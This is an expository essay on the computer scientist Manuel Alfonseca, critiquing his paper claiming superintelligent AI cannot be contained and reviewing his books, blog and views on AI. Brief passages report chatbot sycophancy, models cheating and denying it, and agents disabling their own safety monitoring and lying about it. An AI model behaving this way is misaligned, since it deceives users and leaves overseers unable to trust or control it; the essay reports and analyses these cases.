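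Such a checker does not meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop harmful actions and allow all others. Allowing other actions matters because, as the authors observed, the safest way to confine an AI could make it useless, leaving no reason to build it. But blocking too much is a different kind of failure from letting a dangerous machine out, and the word "contained" in the title suggests the second.

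The same distinction matters for the small but positive error rate that the authors allowed for in 2021. All of those errors could be false alarms. But the error rate is an average over many programs, so a low rate gives little assurance about one unusual machine.

Engineers could also design systems to be easy to check. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, already works for some complex software, and CSER gave an operating system as an example. In a 2025 paper in Scientific Reports on AI systems designed to halt, Melo and others applied the idea to the halting problem. If a system will certainly stop within a known number of steps, a checker can in principle follow any run to its end, but it must still determine whether the result would harm anyone.

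The authors had considered formal verification and rejected it for this purpose, arguing that its techniques cover only highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. They wrote that a superintelligence would need a general programming language and the whole state of the world as its input to help with problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but this is a prediction about engineering that the theorem does not support. Although a general programming language allows programs that nobody can verify, it does not require anyone to write them.

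The authors' more practical worry is harder to dismiss. They wrote that nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, yet people use phones every day with good reason to feel safe. They doubted that a superintelligence would justify the same confidence, partly because systems that learn can change their behaviour. CSER agreed that complex programs may have unintended consequences and called this a great potential source of risk. Any checker would also need a precise definition of harm, which the proof assumes is available. These problems would remain even if the halting problem were decidable.

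### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also claimed that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, because deciding whether a machine is superintelligent is undecidable too. They based this on Rice's theorem, which they described as covering any property that some Turing machines have and others lack.

That description is too broad. Rice's theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. It does not cover every fact about how the program works or how quickly it runs. For instance, anyone can count a machine's states, or run it for a thousand steps on a given input to see whether it stops.

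The claim therefore depends on what "superintelligent" means. If it means giving excellent answers to every possible question, with no time limit, no algorithm can recognise all such programs. But a machine that took a billion years to answer would not be a practical concern. Examiners could instead give a machine a finite set of hard problems and a deadline. A pass would not prove superintelligence in the unlimited sense, and a machine might fail on purpose, but people also judge human ability from limited evidence.

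### Press coverage and Alfonseca's own remarks

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced the journal article on 11 January 2021 in a press release, *Computer Scientists: We Wouldn’t Be Able to Control Superintelligent Machines* (2021). The Max Planck Society published the text under a shortened headline and told readers that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible". Further down, the release gives the narrower result that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

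Rahwan said in the release that a containment algorithm might get stuck, and that it was "unusable" because its users couldn't tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This would be a problem for a checker with no time limit. But users would not be in doubt if the checker kept the AI switched off until it reached a decision, and rejected the AI if it hadn't reached one by a deadline.

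Other outlets followed the release closely. IMDEA Networks Institute's *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021) repeated most of it two days later, and Technology Decisions' *Can we control super-intelligent AI?* (2021) appeared the same day with the answer "Scientists think not". On the website Futurism, Robitzki quoted Cebrián's comment that some machines already perform important tasks without their programmers fully understanding how they learned them. CSER wrote its response in February partly because many popular accounts had presented the paper as a proof that nobody could design complex AI without unintended consequences. The journalists were only partly to blame, because the paper's title is as sweeping as the headlines.

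Alfonseca often criticises science journalism. On 25 March 2021 he published a blog post, *More scientific misrepresentations from the media*, with three examples: stories about the origin of galaxies, the quantum vacuum and brain tissue with a Neanderthal gene. He does not mention the coverage of his own paper in the post.

Before the journal version appeared, Alfonseca wrote a summary for general readers that made claims at least as strong as those in the press release. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics states that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Alfonseca wrote that the paper had proved this law equivalent to the halting problem, and that nobody could therefore ever implement it in a robot. The paper proves less than that. To obey the law, a robot has to choose its own actions well, which does not require it to judge every possible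 program. The clause about inaction makes the law harder to satisfy, because a robot that refused to act whenever it was unsure might let somebody come to harm. But that difficulty comes from the robot's uncertainty about the world and would exist even if every program were sure to stop.

Alfonseca came closest to answering the main objection in 2016, when Motherboard suggested that people might still make an AI behave properly from the start, even if one algorithm cannot predict another's behaviour. He replied that, if superintelligent AI were possible, he believed it would not be feasible to ensure that it never harmed humans.

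## Popular science, novels and the blog, with Alfonseca's views on artificial intelligence

Alfonseca wrote for general readers long before the superintelligence paper made news. He published his first popular-science book, *Human Cultures and Evolution*, in 1979, while he was at IBM. His later ones deal with life on other worlds, time and world population. He also wrote science articles for the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia*.

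### Books on evolution and faith

The most ambitious of these books is *The Fifth Level of Evolution*, which first appeared in Spanish in 2005. In March 2026 Alfonseca published a short account of its thesis, which a language model had drafted from his blog and he had corrected by hand. According to this account, life has risen through several levels, from nucleic acids (the molecules that carry genes) to multicellular bodies, and at each step individuals united into a larger organism. The parts must serve the whole, and cancer occurs when cells stop doing so. The next union would produce a fifth level, a superorganism that Alfonseca identifies with the Omega Point, the final unity towards which the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought evolution was heading. Biologists agree that complex cells and multicellular bodies arose when simpler units combined, but this doesn't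 show that another such union must follow.

Alfonseca is a Catholic, and several of his books argue that science and Christian faith are compatible. In one from 2014, which he edited with Francisco José Soler Gil, his co-author on fine tuning, 26 university professors answer 60 questions. The same 2026 text gives the main arguments. The first is that science studies matter, so it cannot prove that an immaterial God does not exist. The second is that fine tuning is what one would expect if God made the universe. The third relies on Gregory Chaitin's proof that no general method can establish that a sequence of data is random, so what looks like chance in evolution might be the output of a designer's program. This protects belief in a designer from one kind of refutation, but it gives no evidence for a designer, since the data would look the same either way. Alfonseca himself described what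 science and reason can offer on God's existence as "inklings" in the title of a March 2025 blog post.

### Novels

By 2015 Alfonseca had published almost thirty books for young readers. In *Interview with Manuel Alfonseca*, a conversation with the Spanish magazine *El Templo de las Mil Puertas* that he translated for his blog, Alfonseca (2015) described how he wrote them. He recalled winning the Lazarillo Award, a Spanish prize for children's literature, in 1988 for *The Ruby of the Ganges*, and La Brújula in 2012 for *The Tartessian Crown*, both historical novels. He has also written fantasy, science fiction and mysteries, and likes to vary the form within a genre. The first four books about Vicky and Gonzalo, two young detectives in 1970s Spain, are a mystery with a touch of fantasy, a story in the manner of Sherlock Holmes, a classic detective puzzle and a complicated intrigue.

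Alfonseca told the magazine that he generally improvises. On the first page of the first Vicky and Gonzalo book, he had the narrator mention Vicky, then stopped to ask himself who she was. A novel took him about two months on holiday or in retirement and about nine when he had a full-time job. He abandoned *The Dwellers of the Night* in 1969 and again after a second attempt in 1998, then finished it in 33 days in 2003. He gave away eight out-of-print novels on his website, where readers downloaded them more than 30,000 times. Amazon sold about 50 copies in a year across all the titles he had for sale there.

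Alfonseca said he kept fiction and computing in "watertight compartments", with one exception, the science-fiction novel *Jacob's Ladder* (2001). Its characters include intelligent software entities that live in simulated environments. Two later novels, *Operation Quatuor* and *Operation Viginti*, are also exceptions because they feature intelligent robots.

### The blog

Alfonseca started his blog in January 2014, as *Divulciencia* in Spanish and *PopulScience* in English. Much of the early material came from a monthly column he had written since May 2008. An October 2008 column on what man is, for example, became one of the first Spanish posts. Most of the English versions date from August 2014 onwards. The blog soon settled into one post a week, on Thursdays, with summer breaks for the Spanish version. Cosmology, evolution, time travel, religion and science fiction are frequent subjects.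 "Traitors to the Human Species", an English post from September 2025, opens with Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which Alfonseca recommends to readers.

The 500th post appeared on 23 January 2025. By March 2026 there were almost 550, and at a friend's suggestion Alfonseca let readers question a language model supplied with all of them. He used Google's NotebookLM, which finds relevant passages in a user's documents and composes answers from them. As a test, he also had it write a post, which was called "5 Keys" but had six points. He promised to keep writing his posts without its help, and later that month covered a radio telescope on the Moon, the Hubble constant and online scams.

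### The Turing test and the Chinese room

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed, roughly, that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for human in written conversation as easily as one person can deceive another. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 33 percent of the people who chatted with it. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have at most a 70 percent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes, so the program just met that figure. Its critics pointed out that people readily forgive the mistakes of a foreign teenager.

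Alfonseca (2014), in *¿Basta la prueba de Turing para definir la “inteligencia artificial”?*, argued that even a program that convincingly passed for a person would not necessarily be intelligent. He relied on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Suppose a program writes Chinese so well that a Chinese woman takes it for a person. Searle, who knows no Chinese, then replaces the computer and follows its program by hand. He sends out the same characters the computer would have sent, and the woman is still convinced, but he has not understood a word. Since the computer only did what Searle did, it did not understand either. Alfonseca adds that Searle, unlike the computer, knows that he doesn't understand. In his view, a machine as intelligent as a human would need to understand what it writes and be conscious of its situation. Alfonseca (2017)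 repeated the argument in *The Turing test*, where he placed such a machine much further in the future than one that passes the test, "assuming that it is possible".

The standard reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the room. No single neuron understands Spanish, but a Spanish speaker's brain does, and perhaps Searle and the listing together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the listing and still not understand Chinese. Alfonseca does not discuss this exchange in either piece. His requirement of consciousness is also hard to apply, because there is no agreed way to test a machine for it.

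In 2014 Alfonseca acknowledged that nobody knew whether a programmer could create consciousness, or even what it means to understand a text. He used this to argue against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would soon escape death by uploading their minds to computers. Alfonseca put the probability of this ever happening at "practically nil", which is hard to justify if the basic questions are still open.

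Two other judgements in the 2014 article about what machines could do are now out of date. Alfonseca wrote that machines still generally could not pass the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported, in "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test", that people who chatted for five minutes with a human and with GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 percent of the time. Alfonseca also thought perfect translation was almost impossible for a machine without an overall picture of the world. For example, *Nos vemos mañana en el banco* can mean "See you tomorrow at the bank" or "See you tomorrow on the bench". Language models now usually resolve such ambiguities from the surrounding text, as human translators do. Neither development refutes the Chinese room argument, whose premise is that the machine converses perfectly.

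### When strong AI might come

In November 2017 Alfonseca wrote a series of posts on AI. In the first, *What is artificial intelligence*, Alfonseca (2017) objected to calling products "smart" when people used to call such things automatic. His examples were benches Ford had installed in London that charged phones, and a tyre Goodyear was testing that could signal when it needed changing. He also argued that much of what was now called artificial intelligence was ordinary computer science. He called programs for particular tasks, such as chess or translation, weak AI. He wrote that strong AI, "the real artificial intelligence", would compete with humans in many activities at once, but was "not yet feasible".

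This definition differs from the one in the 2014 article, where strong AI meant a machine with a mind like a human's, able to understand and to know whether it understands. A machine might do nearly everything people do and still not meet the 2014 definition. Many of Alfonseca's later judgements depend on which definition he is using.

In his next post, on forecasts, Alfonseca (2017) wrote that Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that strong AI would arrive by 2000, moved the date to 2010 in a 1999 book, and later moved it to 2029. Alfonseca is wrong about the last change, because the 1999 book already gives 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test, and Kurzweil made a public bet on that date in 2002.

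Alfonseca countered Kurzweil by citing Ramón López de Mántaras, then director of Spain's main public institute for AI research, who held that no prediction beyond 10 or 15 years has a serious scientific basis. That objection applies to confident late dates as well as early ones, but Alfonseca still cited a survey of 352 experts, giving 2140 as their average date for machines that do all our tasks better than we do. In the survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the experts actually gave this an even chance of happening within 45 years, or by about 2062. The 2140 date fits a differently worded question about automating every job.

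Forecasts have since moved earlier. "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines" (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050. This milestone is narrower than all human tasks, so the two surveys are only roughly comparable.

Alfonseca named common sense as the main obstacle. His examples were that a piece of chalk broken in two makes two pieces of chalk, but half a table is not a table; that people must be awake to eat; and that they cannot remember the future. In 2017 programs had trouble with such facts unless somebody had entered them by hand. Current language models answer questions like these easily, though they still make strange mistakes elsewhere.

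Alfonseca wrote about consciousness again in May and December 2021, asking in the title of the December post whether we will be able to build conscious beings. In November he published "Artificial intelligence or computer algorithms?", another post on the term "artificial intelligence". By 2025 he was refusing to call language models artificial intelligence.

### Testing ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2023 Alfonseca questioned it about physics in two sessions. In the first, on cosmology, he asked for Friedmann's equations, which describe how the universe expands, and ChatGPT left out the cosmological constant term. When he mentioned the constant, ChatGPT produced an apology and the full version, with a note that the term makes the expansion accelerate. He pointed out that the constant could also be negative, and ChatGPT produced another apology.

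In *A conversation with ChatGPT*, Alfonseca (2023) found it most striking that the program never contradicted him. When he told it that most of the successes it had listed for the standard cosmological model were adjustments to known data rather than predictions, it agreed at once. An expert might have objected, since physicists predicted the cosmic background radiation from an early form of the Big Bang theory in 1948, and others detected it only in the 1960s. Alfonseca concluded that using the program made sense only for people who already knew the subject.

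For the second session he prepared traps. ChatGPT stated that tachyons, hypothetical particles faster than light, would have negative time dilation. The factor for time dilation is

`1 / √(1 − v²/c²)`

where *v* is the particle's speed and *c* the speed of light. At twice the speed of light, the expression under the root is 1 − 4 = −3, so the factor is imaginary, as Alfonseca told it. ChatGPT agreed, then claimed that time would therefore run backwards, which does not follow, and withdrew that too when he objected. It also took him several questions to get a plain statement that relativity rules out sending information faster than light.

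Alfonseca (2023), in *Another conversation with ChatGPT*, called ChatGPT an excellent advance in language processing, but only weak AI, and thought it would need some time to become really useful. Many people used it without waiting, and OpenAI (September 2026), in "DevDay 2026 Recap", reported 1.2 billion weekly users. His observation about its agreeableness has held up better. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.

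He also hoped that chatbots would not replace search engines, because he wanted to know where information came from. He trusted a philosophy professor and a Facebook user to different degrees, and had corrected dozens of errors in Wikipedia. Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, which partly addresses his concern if readers follow the links.

In *Is research on LLM AI slowing down?*, Alfonseca (October 2024) described artificial intelligence as swinging between excessive optimism and "unbridled pessimism" since the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that named the field, where researchers hoped for a chess champion within ten years. Progress has not slowed since he wrote. Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025), in "Remote Labor Index", gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent did 2.5 percent of them at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic (November 2026),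 in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", reported 41.3 percent.

### Hallucinations

Since ChatGPT appeared, Alfonseca has warned readers that language models give false answers in convincing prose. *Hallucinations or Lies* (Alfonseca, 2025) attributed this to the models' method, which is to add one word at a time, choosing among those that most often followed the previous words in billions of files, with no guarantee that the result is true. Alfonseca had imitated this process with a program of only 18 instructions.

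The conclusion is right, but the description leaves out most of how a model works. A model calculates the probabilities with a neural network, because almost any passage of a few dozen words is new and the model cannot look up which words followed it. Developers then train the network further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers. This can make a model more accurate, or more likely to admit ignorance, in ways that an 18-line program cannot show.

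Alfonseca also tested models himself by describing the plot of a book whose title he had forgotten and asking them to identify it. His latest attempt involved a Jules Verne novel about an expedition to see a solar eclipse. Google's Gemini suggested *The Green Ray* and then *The Chase of the Golden Meteor*, neither of which has an eclipse. Alfonseca went through Wikipedia's list of Verne's works, struck out those he knew well or had never read, and found the right book, *The Fur Country*, on his first try. He wrote that the models had failed every time he had tried this, but admitted that his experience was not statistically significant.

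For stronger evidence, he cited an OpenAI study, which he knew through an article in *Computerworld*, as proof that hallucinations are mathematically inevitable. OpenAI's researchers showed that a model trained only to predict text will make some errors, but the company concluded nearly the opposite in its own summary, calling hallucinations avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

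Measurements from late 2026 support OpenAI's reading. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, recorded how often models guessed when they could not answer a factual question correctly. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), it reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The next month it found a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can evidently reduce guessing greatly, but Alfonseca's advice to check the answers still holds for widely used models.

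In the same post he passed on a report that language models cheat and refuse to admit it when caught. ABC News has since described worse cases in "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026), in which two agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring and one then falsely denied it. Outside the superintelligence paper, though, the danger Alfonseca stresses is misplaced trust. When Albania appointed a language model as a minister in September 2025, he blamed the "stupidity and incompetence" of politicians.

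### What strong AI would need

Alfonseca wrote in *Natural and artificial intelligence* (January 2026) that strong AI "doesn't yet exist" and that reaching it would take a radical change of approach. He drew his reasons from the epilogue of *Free Agents*, Kevin Mitchell's book on the origins of consciousness and free will.

One of Alfonseca's arguments is that language models break down on situations their training data do not cover, while humans and other animals deal with such situations all the time. This was too sweeping. Models may still fail on unfamiliar tasks that people find easy, but novelty alone does not make them fail. In "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The training data could not have contained the proof.

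Another reason is causality. If event Y always follows event X, X may cause Y, or the two may only be correlated. An animal can find out by blocking X and seeing whether Y disappears. Alfonseca thought it clear that current programs cannot intervene in the world like this. But when he wrote, coding agents were already doing so within a computer by changing a line, running the program and checking whether the fault had gone. Mitchell's condition allows for this, since he accepts both robots and software that acts in simulated environments.

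Robots have advanced too. In October 2025 Alfonseca remarked on the huge sums companies were putting into humanoid robots for the home. In "Gemini Robotics 2.5", Google DeepMind (November 2026) reported that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. Factories are more orderly than homes, however, and Mitchell thinks intelligence requires more than the ability to act. In his view, it has to grow out of a system's own experience from the beginning, whereas language models start from text that people wrote.

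Alfonseca's argument from energy has held up best. He observed that even a blue whale is much smaller than a data centre and uses far less power, and that no animal can train on millions of examples. But this shows that animals evolved a more efficient design, and a machine that needs more power and data can still be capable.

Under the 2017 definition, which requires AI to compete with humans in many activities, Alfonseca's statement that strong AI does not exist has become hard to defend, at least for work done on a computer. None of these results settles the question under the 2014 definition, which requires understanding and consciousness. Alfonseca noted with amusement that he had used Mitchell's two routes to strong AI, robots and software in simulated worlds, in his novels. He described himself as an author who doubts that anyone will achieve it, "at least in the short term".
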